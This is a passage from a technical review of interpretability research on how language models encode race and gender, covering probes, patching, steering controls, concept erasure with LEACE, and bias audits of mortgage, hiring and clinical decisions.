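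Unlike a linear probe, patching passes the inserted state through most of the model's layers, so the result depends on how well that version of the model answers a multiple-choice question. The base model's scores suggest that it answered poorly. Its score was −0.022 both when the words were ambiguous and when the prompt called them colours, and names moved it only to −0.038. Sun and colleagues conclude that the base model represents both meanings about equally, but the test may not work on that model, since it hardly distinguishes names from colours.

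Alignment can also enlarge such scores by making a model's probabilities more extreme. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports higher gender-bias scores after training on human preferences, and attributes them to this sharpening. A comparison model without that training had similar scores when the researchers sharpened its probabilities. Sharpening can't easily explain Sun and colleagues' behavioural results, because it doesn't change which answer is most probable. It could explain part of the difference between −0.038 and −0.345 for names, but it is a less likely explanation for the ambiguous words, whose score changed from slightly negative to clearly positive.

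Sun and colleagues also used a second method. They inserted hidden states from the 70B models into a prompt that asked the same model to explain them in words, and counted the explanations that mentioned race. The average count fell from 96.4 in the base model to 24.8 in the aligned one on implicit prompts, and from 129.6 to 51.9 on explicit prompts. The drop on explicit prompts is larger than expected if alignment affected only ambiguous contexts. The aligned model may represent race less even in explicit prompts, or it may just be less likely to write about race when asked to explain something.

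### Restoring race information

Sun and colleagues then tested whether restoring information about race to the aligned 8B model's hidden states would reduce its implicit bias. They recorded the states for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and used them to replace the states in the association prompts. The share of answers linking black with the negative word fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

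| Negative word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 90.0% | 57.5% |
| Unpleasant adjective | 100% | 75.0% |
| Term for guilt | 100% | 82.5% |

Replacing states in layers 5 to 14 worked best, and replacements that began after layer 18 had little or no effect. This supports the claim that racial information in the earlier layers affects the answer. The evidence would be stronger with a control that inserted states from "Colour: black and white", since any replacement might disturb the association.

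They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to people. This lowered implicit bias to 42.4%, close to the 50% expected without bias. Fine-tuning only layers 1–20 lowered it to 42.3%, while fine-tuning only layers 21–32 left it at 58.7%. The model failed to give a clear answer in 0.7% of cases before fine-tuning, 3.7% when only the early layers were changed, and 17.4% when only the later layers were changed. This experiment is harder to interpret because many of the training answers also described discrimination. One said that Black and White leaders often face different expectations because of bias. The model may have learned to be careful about racial bias as well as to interpret the words as racial.

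Sun and colleagues propose that representing race activates the model's safety behaviour, which then prevents the biased answer. However, they ran the patching and interventions on the 8B model, while the sharp contrast between explicit and implicit bias comes from the 70B model. The aligned 8B model agreed with explicit stereotypes 61.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for the aligned 70B model. Repeating the interventions on the 70B model would show whether the explanation holds there.

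### A pattern that was there before alignment

Rennard and Xypolopoulos reached a different conclusion about where the neglect of race comes from. They had models predict how groups of Americans, such as Black Republicans, would answer questions from a large survey, then compared the predictions with the real answers. When a profile had two attributes, the models mostly predicted answers as if given only one.

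To identify which attribute a model kept, they compared its error for Black Republicans with its errors for Black people and for Republicans separately. If the first error had nearly the same direction as the error for Republicans, they counted party as kept and race as dropped. They then took the share of cases in which the model kept race and subtracted the share in which race had the larger effect on real people's answers. A negative result means the model drops race too often.

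| Model and attribute | Base model | Change after alignment, same prompt | Smallest change the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, race | −10.8 points | +0.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, religion | −5.3 points | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B, race | −7.3 points | −1.2 | 5.8 |
| Mistral 7B, religion | −3.6 points | +1.9 | 5.3 |

Switching Llama to its chat template changed the result for race by 0.0 points and lowered the result for religion by 0.4 points. Most of the neglect was therefore present before alignment, at least in Llama. The evidence from Mistral is weaker, especially for religion, where the test could have missed a change larger than the whole deficit.

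These results don't contradict those of Sun and colleagues. The survey profiles stated race outright, so "Black" was not ambiguous between a race and a colour. The survey task also measures how much race matters relative to party or age in predicting opinions, while Sun and colleagues' task measures stereotyped associations, which alignment training is more likely to target. But the survey results are a reason not to assume that alignment caused the way an aligned model handles race. They also leave open whether race was missing from the hidden states or was present but had little effect. Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest testing this with probes.

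### Gender in encoder models

Researchers have measured gender encoding layer by layer before and after training, but in older models without alignment training. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used online biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset to study BERT, RoBERTa and other *encoders*, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search and classification.

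They measured how much the hidden states help to compress a list of gender labels, rather than how accurately a probe predicts them. The probe learns from a small block of labels, predicts the next block, and then learns from that block too. The better it predicts from few examples, the shorter the compressed list, or code. A *compression* of 20 means the code is 20 times shorter than it would be if each label were a coin toss. This measure can still distinguish two models when both probes are almost perfectly accurate. In all the pretrained encoders, compression was highest at the final layer.

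Debiasing often failed to lower compression, the measure of gender information in the hidden states. In BERT-large, final-layer compression fell only from 23.1 to 20.3 when developers trained on text with altered gender terms after pretraining, but it fell to 12.0 when they used such text from the start. In BERT-base, extra training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, raised compression from 23.5 to 24.6, even though the model improved on all three tests of biased output. The suppression hypothesis predicts this combination of less bias in the output and at least as much gender information in the hidden states.

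Ordinary fine-tuning had the opposite effect. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained the encoders to predict people's occupations from the biographies, gender compression fell sharply, mostly in the last layers, and was often lower than in randomly initialised models trained on the same task. Further training can therefore unintentionally make gender much harder to extract. This may not apply to alignment training, since a chat model still needs gender to choose between "he" and "she".

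### The closest layer-by-layer comparisons

No published study appears to have trained linear probes for gender or ethnicity on text at every layer of both a base model and its aligned version. The two closest comparisons use images and speech.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) compares the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, using pictures of workers whose gender is not visible. For each part of a picture, the researchers found the 20 gendered words whose vectors were closest to its hidden state, and scored the balance between male and female words. In both versions, pictures of nurses and florists leaned female in the middle layers, and this signal weakened towards the last layers. It weakened less in the base model, so the researchers conclude that pretraining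 created the pattern and alignment amplified it.

Their result may not hold for text. When they gave a model only occupation names, the female signal for nurses and florists grew stronger in the late layers. They also trained a linear probe, which reached 97% accuracy at layer 4 on pictures with visible gender, but they used the nearest-word score, not the probe, for the comparison with the base model.

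Comparing a model before and after training requires probing more than one token position. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) describes probes for a speaker's gender in the speech model Wav2Vec2, before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition. In the final layer of the pretrained model, a probe trained at one position in the recording usually worked at others. After fine-tuning, gender was still readable at the first and last positions but had disappeared from almost all the others. A researcher who probed only one position could therefore have concluded that fine-tuning removed gender completely or not at all, depending on the position.

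### What a direct test would look like

OLMo 3 would suit a direct test because its developer publishes a version after each training stage. A researcher could give every version the same plain-text prompts, some with names and some with weaker cues such as occupations, and train a new probe for each layer of each version. Running the aligned versions again with their chat template would separate the effect of the format from the effect of training. The test would also need to probe several token positions, and the final layer both before and after normalisation.

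The researcher should also apply the base model's probes to the aligned versions without retraining them. If these probes fail but probes trained on the aligned model succeed, alignment has moved the attribute to a different direction without removing it. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* that probes trained on base models sometimes transfer to their aligned versions. Transfer seems to depend on the concept. Du (2025) reports in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the direction for truthfulness is very similar before and after post-training, while the direction for refusing a request is different. It is still an open question whether gender and ethnicity are more like truthfulness or refusal in this respect.

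## Testing whether the model uses what can be read

A perfect probe score, before or after alignment training, shows only that the attribute and the hidden states vary together. For example, a model might encode that a loan applicant is a woman so that it can later write "she", but base its decision only on her income and credit history. A probe could read her gender from the hidden states, even though a man with the same finances would get the same decision. Testing whether the decision depends on gender requires an intervention.

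### Swapping, patching and steering

The simplest intervention is a *prompt swap*, which replaces "Mark" with "Maria" and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. All the hidden states still come from ordinary text, so real users could see any resulting change in the output. A swap doesn't show which hidden states produced the change, and a new name can suggest a different age or class as well as a different gender.

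Activation patching, which Sun and colleagues used to study "black" and "white", can locate the effect. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "The technician told the customer that she". The researcher replaces the outputs of some attention heads or neurons with those from the version ending in "he". If the model's output moves towards its output for the "he" version, those components carry information that the model uses.

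Steering adds a vector to the hidden state h:

h̃ = h + dαμ

Here μ is the average difference between two groups' hidden states, d is +1 or −1 and sets the direction, and α is the strength. With α = 1, the researcher adds the average difference that the two groups' prompts produce naturally, and with α = 40, forty times that difference.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) discusses one explanation for why steering works. If the model's log-odds for "woman" are a linear function of the hidden state, w·h + b, then adding the steering vector μ, scaled by α, to h raises them by α(w·μ) whatever the text is. If w·μ is 0.5 and α is 4, the log-odds rise by 2, which raises a probability from 50% to 88%.

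### Controls for steering

A long enough vector will disturb a model whatever its direction, so a changed decision is weak evidence without controls.

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Add random vectors of the same length as μ | Any disturbance of this size changes the decision |
| Placebo groups | Compute μ from two lists of names of the same race, then rescale it to the same length | Any two lists of names would do |
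| Both directions | Add and subtract μ, for both groups and both starting decisions | Steering pushes every decision towards the same answer |
| Coherence | Check that the permitted answers still have a high probability | The model no longer responds to the task |

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested control directions when steering models towards correct answers. In Qwen2-7B, a random direction changed the result by −0.8 percentage points and a direction at right angles to the learned one changed it by −0.3. Neither change was significant. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a test that added vectors 0.4 times as long as the hidden state. A check on the procedure failed, so the paper reports the result as uninterpretable.

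A failed attempt at steering is also weak evidence that the model ignores an attribute. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering's reliability varies across concepts, prompt templates, datasets and layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences between paired prompts point in similar directions and the two groups are clearly separated along the vector. If either condition fails, the researcher may have the wrong vector.

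### Steering mortgage decisions

Tripathy and Buckmann tested steering on 100 of their pairs of mortgage applications. Without steering, Gemma-3-12B-IT approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names. To steer the model, the researchers added the racial difference vector at every second layer from 0 to 46, with strengths from 5 to 40, and recorded the *flip rate*, the share of decisions that changed.

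Steering at layers 18 to 24 with a strength of 40 turned almost all 32 approvals of White-named applicants into denials. Steering at the early and late layers had little effect.

The vector for the difference between the groups was longest in the late layers, which was puzzling. To test whether this was only noise, Tripathy and Buckmann added the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 at layer 24. At a strength of only 10, the vectors from layers 44 and 46 could flip more decisions than layer 24's own vector did, and the one from layer 46 flipped every approval. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal while learning not to use it in later layers.

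The comparison between the vectors is unfair because it matched their strengths and not their lengths. The difference has a length of about 1,200 near its peak, so a strength of 10 adds a vector of length 12,000 or so. Layer 24's own vector is about 1% as long as the states there. If those states had a length of 20,000, for instance, the vector's length would be 200, and even a strength of 40 would add only 8,000. The late vectors may flip more decisions just because they are longer.

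Learned suppression isn't needed to explain the late layers' insensitivity either. By layer 30 the model may already have computed its decision and stored it in the residual stream. Changing the racial component after that wouldn't affect the answer, even if the model had used race in earlier layers.

The placebo test has a similar problem with length. Vectors computed from names of the same race flipped far fewer approvals than the racial vector. This suggests that race matters, but the placebo vectors were also much shorter, both absolutely and relative to the hidden states, so applying them at the same strength changed the states less. Tripathy and Buckmann did not report a test with placebo or random vectors rescaled to the length of the racial one.

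### Effects in one direction only

In Gemma, steering approved applicants with White names towards the Black average produced denials, but steering denied applicants with Black names towards the White average produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, steering was instead most effective on applicants with Black names, and it worked in later layers. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this asymmetry as a directional bias that tests of the output can't detect.

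Flip rates alone can't show whether steering has a stronger effect in one direction, because they also depend on how close each decision was. Suppose the score for approval minus the score for denial is +1 for approved applicants and −4 for denied ones, and steering moves it by 2 in either direction. Every approval then flips and no denial does, even though the shift is the same size in both directions. Gemma denied about two thirds of these applicants, and many of those denied may have been far from the threshold. Reporting the average change in the score difference would avoid this problem.

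Comparing approved applicants from both groups is a better test, because subtracting the vector from the states of Black-named applicants disturbs them exactly as much as adding it disturbs those of White-named applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann report that steering Gemma was markedly less effective when they reversed both the group and the direction. If this holds for approved applicants, the size of the disturbance can't fully explain the denials. But Qwen showed the opposite pattern, so it is still hard to attribute the asymmetry to one association between race and creditworthiness that both models learned from text.

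The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show why the coherence check matters. At the layers where steering had an effect, the total probability of the two permitted answers fell below 0.5. Because the test allowed no other tokens, the model returned "A" or "B" even when steering had largely stopped it from answering the question.

### What forty times the natural difference can show

Adding a vector changes both the length and the direction of a hidden state. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that probes for four sets of concepts did about as well when every state had the same length, while length alone was hardly better than guessing. The change in direction is therefore the more important one to check. In Gemma, the racial difference was about 1% as long as a state. If it is at right angles to the state, the effect of each strength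 is easy to calculate:

| Strength α | Added vector, as a share of the state's length | Cosine similarity to the original state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99995 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.995 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.981 |
| 40 | 40% | 0.928 |

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how much unaltered states in Gemma 3 vary from one trial to another on a different task, and found that the middle 90% of cosine similarities ranged from 0.997 to 1.000. By that rough standard, a strength of 5 would be within the natural range, 10 slightly outside it, and 40 far outside. The natural range for mortgage applications may differ, but anyone with the recorded states could measure it.

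Steering can also have strong effects when the natural difference between the groups has a negligible one. Suppose the score difference changes in proportion to the steering strength α, and an applicant's decision flips to a denial only when α reaches 40. The natural difference, which corresponds to α = 1, then moves that applicant one fortieth of the way to a denial. Tripathy and Buckmann tested no strength between 0 and 5, so their flip rates don't show what happens at 1.

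The experiment shows that Gemma's middle layers are sensitive to a large shift along this direction, but not that an applicant's name causes such a shift in ordinary use. The nearly equal approval rates are evidence that, on average, it doesn't.

### Pathways that ordinary text never activates

The effect may also not be proportional to the strength of the intervention. For example, a neuron might push the model towards denial only when its input exceeds 10, while a change of name moves this input by 0.5. If no ordinary name activates the neuron, adding forty times the difference could still activate it by moving the input by 20. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a departure from natural states "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways like this one, and "harmless" if it has no effect on later layers.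 They found that common interventions, including steering by an average difference, often push states outside the natural range.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to see how well researchers could detect the problem. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change.

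Liu and Chen then trained a method to search for the direction that best changes the pronoun. For the three types of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81–100% of its successes came mainly through the planted pathways. The hidden states in these successes were no farther from natural states than those in genuine successes. The distance to the nearest natural state had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46 as a detector, which is worse than guessing. A high cosine similarity therefore does not guarantee that an intervention works through the model's normal computation.

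Results for the unmodified models were more reassuring. Average-difference steering with strengths up to 5 depended on neurons outside their normal range in at most 0.2% of successful cases. However, the check almost always missed pathways in which each neuron was within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. These results are also weak evidence about steering at a strength of 40.

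### A faithful map that the answers barely reflect

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested how much a model's ordinary answers depend on what it encodes. The prompts described survey respondents by two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, which gave 169 groups of six types. The survey data came from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel.

For each pair of groups of the same type, Robbani measured how far apart their real survey answers were and how far apart their vectors were in the base model Mistral-7B. The rank correlation between these distances is high if groups with similar opinions also have vectors that are close together. This is stricter than readability, since a probe could tell all the groups apart even if the distances between their vectors were unrelated to their opinions.

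The best matches came from single attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Some of the 1,024 heads could score well by chance, so Robbani chose each head on some of the data and scored it on the rest. The table compares these scores with the effect of replacing the whole identity in the prompt, as a share of the model's total prediction error.

| Attributes | Match with survey data | Effect of identity swap, base model | Effect of identity swap, aligned model |
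|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% | 2.9% |

The overall effect in the base model was under 2% of the error on Robbani's original questions and 3.2% on the questions used for the table. In the aligned version it was 3.9%. Lu and colleagues found a weak correlation between internal shifts and changes in recommendations, which also suggests that a difference in the hidden states can have little effect on the output.

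The 2% figure may understate the effect. The model's answers were far from the survey data for every group, so even a model that reproduced the real gap between two groups might move by only a small share of its error. In one of Robbani's examples, younger and older people differed by 11 points and the model's predictions differed by 1.7 points, about 15% of the real gap. The original measure also counts only movement towards the new group's real answers, so it can miss movement in an irrelevant direction. It also uses the probabilities of answer letters, which may respond to identity less than free text does.

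Robbani then used patching to look for where identity affects the answers. In the main test, he

ad outputs throughout layer 11 (32 in all) were copied from one group's prompt into another's, at the tokens that stated the identity. For race combined with ideology, this moved predictions 42% as far towards the new group's real answers as a full identity swap did (p = 0.002). No other effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and the match with survey data was among the weakest for this type of identity. The patch replaced race and ideology together, so the effect may have little to do with race.

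One head in layer 11 matched the survey data for all six types, but patching it alone never moved predictions significantly in the right direction. For race combined with religion, it moved them the wrong way. When Robbani repeated this test with the copied numbers shuffled, the output changed about twice as much but in no consistent direction, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the original result.

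Amplifying the patch did not reveal a hidden effect either. Robbani used the formula x + α(d − x), where x is a head's original output, d is its output from the other prompt, and α is the strength of the patch. A strength of 1 replaces x with d, and a strength of 5 moves the output five times as far in the same direction. At 5, the predictions moved away from the new group's real answers in all three types tested.

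The model may use identity even if patching one layer has little effect, because other layers still carry the original identity information. For age and party, patching layers 11 and 18 together gave nearly the same result as patching layer 11 alone. Robbani did not test this for education and income, where such redundancy could matter most.

### Neurons associated with race and ethnicity

Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many separate features, to look for individual features behind the racial difference in Gemma. The features that differed most between the groups had no evident connection with race. The researchers suggest that racial information may be spread over many features.

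Hu and colleagues also found a distributed pattern, but the individual neurons were easier to interpret. Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In the last four layers of three aligned models, the researchers selected neurons whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as a race probe's weights, then checked which tokens each neuron promoted. One neuron in Llama promoted Chinese surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang", and another promoted "Jamaica" and "Caribbean". A neuron in Qwen promoted "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation".

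To test whether such neurons affect answers, Hu and colleagues had the models infer a patient's race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients Asian. Of Qwen's 36 errors, 27 were of the same kind, while Mistral's most common error was to label White patients Black. The researchers then made the relevant neurons' activations strongly negative by multiplying positive values by −5 and negative values by 5.

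Changing the neurons found from direct mentions of race eliminated the most common wrong label in all three models. The share of correct answers on the misclassified notes rose to 100% in Qwen, about 80% in Llama and 75% in Mistral. Changing the neurons found from indirect mentions worked less well and left some of the original errors. Stronger interventions damaged the models, and 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable at a factor of 20.

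These results show that the neurons can change the answer, but not that they caused the mistakes. In Llama, the "Asian" neurons from direct mentions had an average activation of −0.59 when the model wrongly labelled White patients Asian. On average, they were already making that label less likely, and the intervention strengthened this effect. The "Asian" neurons from indirect mentions were more active, at +0.33, but changing them had less effect. As Hu and colleagues point out, high activation does not necessarily mean strong causal influence.

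The task also asked for a racial label, and the neurons promote words for racial groups just before the output, so it is unsurprising that suppressing "Asian" neurons makes the answer "Asian" less likely. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. It would also be useful to know how many Asian patients the altered models still labelled correctly.

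### When steering predicts an ordinary effect

Steering is more informative when it keeps hidden states within their natural range and a prompt swap then confirms the result. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) designed a procedure for this in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They remove the gender component from a hidden state and add λv, where v is the gender vector. They scale v so that λ from −1 to 1 covers the range the model showed on separate validation texts.

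Cyberey and colleagues ran one test on 1,000 loan applicants' profiles. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, Llama 3.1 8B's average probability of "bad credit" was only 0.69 points lower for women than for men. Steering the model towards "female" lowered that probability by 5.11 points per unit of λ, or about 10 points over the full range. They then replaced the stated gender with first names. With the most strongly gendered names, the probability of "bad credit" was 4.26 points lower for women than for men.

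The results with names show that the effect can occur with ordinary text, even though it was barely detectable with the explicit swap. The size of the effect depended heavily on the choice of names, and the gap fell to 1.26 points when Cyberey and colleagues also included slightly less gendered ones.

They also checked whether steering had changed how the model used other information. They estimated how much of the variation in predictions each profile variable explained. In Llama, credit history's share was 0.33 without gender information and 0.34 with steering. No leading variable's share changed by more than 0.01 in any of the four models, so the gender vector apparently didn't affect the rest of the assessment much.

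In their judicial task, the models decided whether to convict a defendant on the basis of one unrelated statement. Steering towards "Black" raised the conviction rate in all four models, with both race vectors tested. When the prompt instead stated the defendant's race, all four convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 percentage points. An auditor who reported only the steering result would therefore get the direction of the explicit effect wrong. Alignment training may have taught the models to be more careful when race is explicit, and steering may bypass that caution.

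Natural effects are not always small. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) tests models on dilemmas in which two people favour different values. Models changed some decisions when only the two people's genders were swapped, and every model supported the same choice more often when the woman favoured it.

### What an auditor may conclude

An auditor should start with prompt swaps because they measure what applicants would experience. The swaps should use several kinds of cue, with neutral edits for comparison. The auditor can then use steering to look for possible hidden effects and decide which prompts to try next.

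| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the attribute, and nobody has tried an intervention | The information is available, but its use is unknown |
| Swapping the identity changes decisions more than a neutral edit does | The model treats the groups differently in ordinary use |
| Swapping the identity has no detectable effect in a large enough test | There is no sizeable average effect for these cues and this task, though other cues may have one |
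| Steering within the natural range changes decisions, and equally long control vectors don't | The decision probably depends on this direction, so the auditor should look for ordinary prompts with the same effect |
| Only vectors far outside the natural range change decisions | Someone able to edit the hidden states could bias the model, but this is not evidence of discrimination in ordinary use |
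| Steering or patching has no effect | The vector, layer or strength may be wrong, or other layers may carry the same information |

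## Removing the attribute and checking the removal

If a hiring model's decisions depend on an applicant's gender, its operator can edit the hidden states during each run so that later layers receive less information about gender. Researchers call this *concept erasure*. A short formula is enough to make gender linearly unreadable in a given set of hidden states, but it takes much more work to show that the model no longer uses gender and that its decisions are fairer.

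### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

*LEACE* proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if every group has the same average hidden state. This holds for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. A loss is convex if the loss at an average output is never higher than the average of the losses. The paper's method, also called LEACE, is based on this theorem.

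The proof uses the fact that a linear probe's average output over a group equals its output for the group's average hidden state. Because the loss is convex, the group's average loss is at least the loss at that output. If all groups share one average hidden state, that output is the same for every group, so the probe does no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if two averages differ, a small weight along the difference raises one group's scores relative to the other's and lowers the logistic loss.

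A one-coordinate example shows the limits of this guarantee. Suppose group A has points at 0 and 4, and group B has points at 1 and 3. Both groups average 2, so logistic regression gives the coordinate a weight of zero and cannot separate them. But A's points are both 2 away from the average and B's are both 1 away, so a classifier that uses the distance from 2 separates the groups perfectly.

The guarantee also applies to loss, not accuracy. A hand-picked rule that assigns everything above 3.5 to group A gets three of the four points right. AUC can also exceed 0.5. If A has points at 0, 3 and 3, and B has three points at 2, both averages are 2, but A has the higher value in six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.67.

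### Repeated projection and LEACE

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes an older, iterative method for making an attribute linearly unreadable. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the component of every vector along the classifier's weights, and trains a new classifier on what remains. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

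The method needs many rounds because a classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from the difference between the averages. In the earlier example, text length affects both coordinates, with group A at (3, 1), (5, 2) and (5, 3), and group B at (1, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3). The averages differ by (2, 0), but the successful probe had weights (1, −1). Removing the component along those weights leaves averages that differ by (1, 1), so a second probe can still beat guessing. Removing that direction as well reduces every vector to zero.

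LEACE equalises the averages in one step. For two groups, its formula reduces to

r(h) = h − Δ × [v·(h − μ)] / (v·Δ), with v = Σ⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix. LEACE uses v, the direction of the corrected probe described earlier, to measure how far a state lies towards one group, then moves the state back along Δ.

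In the example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the second plus 4/3. The points (3, 1) and (1, 1) both move to (7/3, 1), and the other points also meet in pairs, so the groups become identical. The first coordinate still varies with length. Setting it to its average of 10/3 would also make the groups identical, but it would discard the length information there and raise the mean squared distance the points move from 1.22 to 1.89. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit with a constant term achieves the same protection with a smaller mean squared change.

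Repeated projection can have much larger side effects than LEACE. In an experiment that removed 18 grammatical categories from BERT's hidden states, 20 rounds of repeated projection eliminated 360 dimensions and still left the categories partly readable, while LEACE eliminated 17. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) similarly reports that one projection along the difference in averages protected gender about as well as 35 rounds of repeated projection. For two groups, removing one direction is enough to block linear probes on the data used to fit the edit, although Ravfogel and colleagues had concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

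### Gender can stay readable within a profession

Belrose and colleagues also tested LEACE on the Bias in Bios biographies, where a classifier predicts each person's profession from BERT's last hidden state. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession, combined over all professions. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited states, the gap rose to 0.158.

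One likely reason is that equal averages over the whole dataset can hide differences within each profession. Suppose 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are engineers, with the proportions reversed for men. On one coordinate, female nurses average 2 and male nurses 5, while female engineers average −3 and male engineers 0. Women and men each average 1 overall, although women average 3 lower than men within each profession. A probe trained only on nurses can still predict gender.

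Making the averages equal within each profession creates the opposite problem. If nurses of either gender average 5 and engineers of either gender average 0, women average 4 overall and men average 1, so gender is readable again through profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the attribute and the task are associated, no edit can block linear probes both overall and within each task category while keeping a linear signal for the task.

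One experiment used vectors from chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment. LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear probe for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, while a version that equalised the averages within each diagnosis lowered it only to 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attack that could use nonlinear classifiers detected the tube about equally well after either version, with an AUC of about 0.77. An operator who removes gender therefore has to decide whether the model may still use gender differences that follow from profession.

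### Editing a model that screens job applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited four aligned open models while the models decided which applicants to interview. They used real CVs and changed only the names and pronouns. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

These instructions worked well with simple prompts, but gaps in interview rates appeared when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. The gaps always favoured Black and female applicants. The largest gap across all the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, was 12 percentage points. Among the four open models, the largest was 11 points, for Mistral Small 24B.

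Their edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on machine-written decision scenarios that signal different groups, and average the hidden states for each group over all tokens. This gives two averages, r₊ and r₋, at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
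4. When the model screens a real applicant, replace each hidden state h with h − (h·u − b)u. Do this for race and gender, at every token and every layer.

The edit sets every state's value along u to the midpoint of the two averages. If the averages are 104 and 96, the midpoint is 100, and a state at 97 moves by 3. Plain deletion would set the value to zero and move that state by 97. Karvonen and Marks found that plain deletion worked in early tests on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest that the exceptionally large norms of Gemma-3's hidden states may be responsible, which would make sense if the midpoint in those models is far from zero.

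The midpoint edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. General ability, measured with the multiple-choice exam MMLU, fell slightly in three models and noticeably in the fourth.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before, realistic prompts | Interview rate after, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
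| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but this can't explain the largest change. The two groups are the same size, so closing an 11-point gap by moving both to a rate between their original ones changes the average by at most 5.5 points. Gemma-3 12B's average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit apparently also made this model more likely to interview candidates regardless of group.

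### Checks after the edit

An operator should train a fresh probe, try a nonlinear one, test later layers, use new cues and measure the outputs.

The fresh probe is necessary because the old one may rely only on u. Karvonen and Marks's edit makes the value along u constant, so such a probe will fail, but with the formula as they write it, the group averages can still differ in other directions. For example, if the averages differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, the scaled direction is parallel to (2, 2), and removing it leaves a difference of (0.5, −0.5). Belrose and colleagues' theorem implies that a fresh linear probe could use this difference. Karvonen and Marks's results concern the models' decisions, so they do not show whether race and gender became unreadable.

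The new probe also needs to be tested on texts that were not used to fit the edit. He and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors from four image models, using 85 pairs of celebrity face attributes. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, its average AUC ranged from 0.538 to 0.554 across the models.

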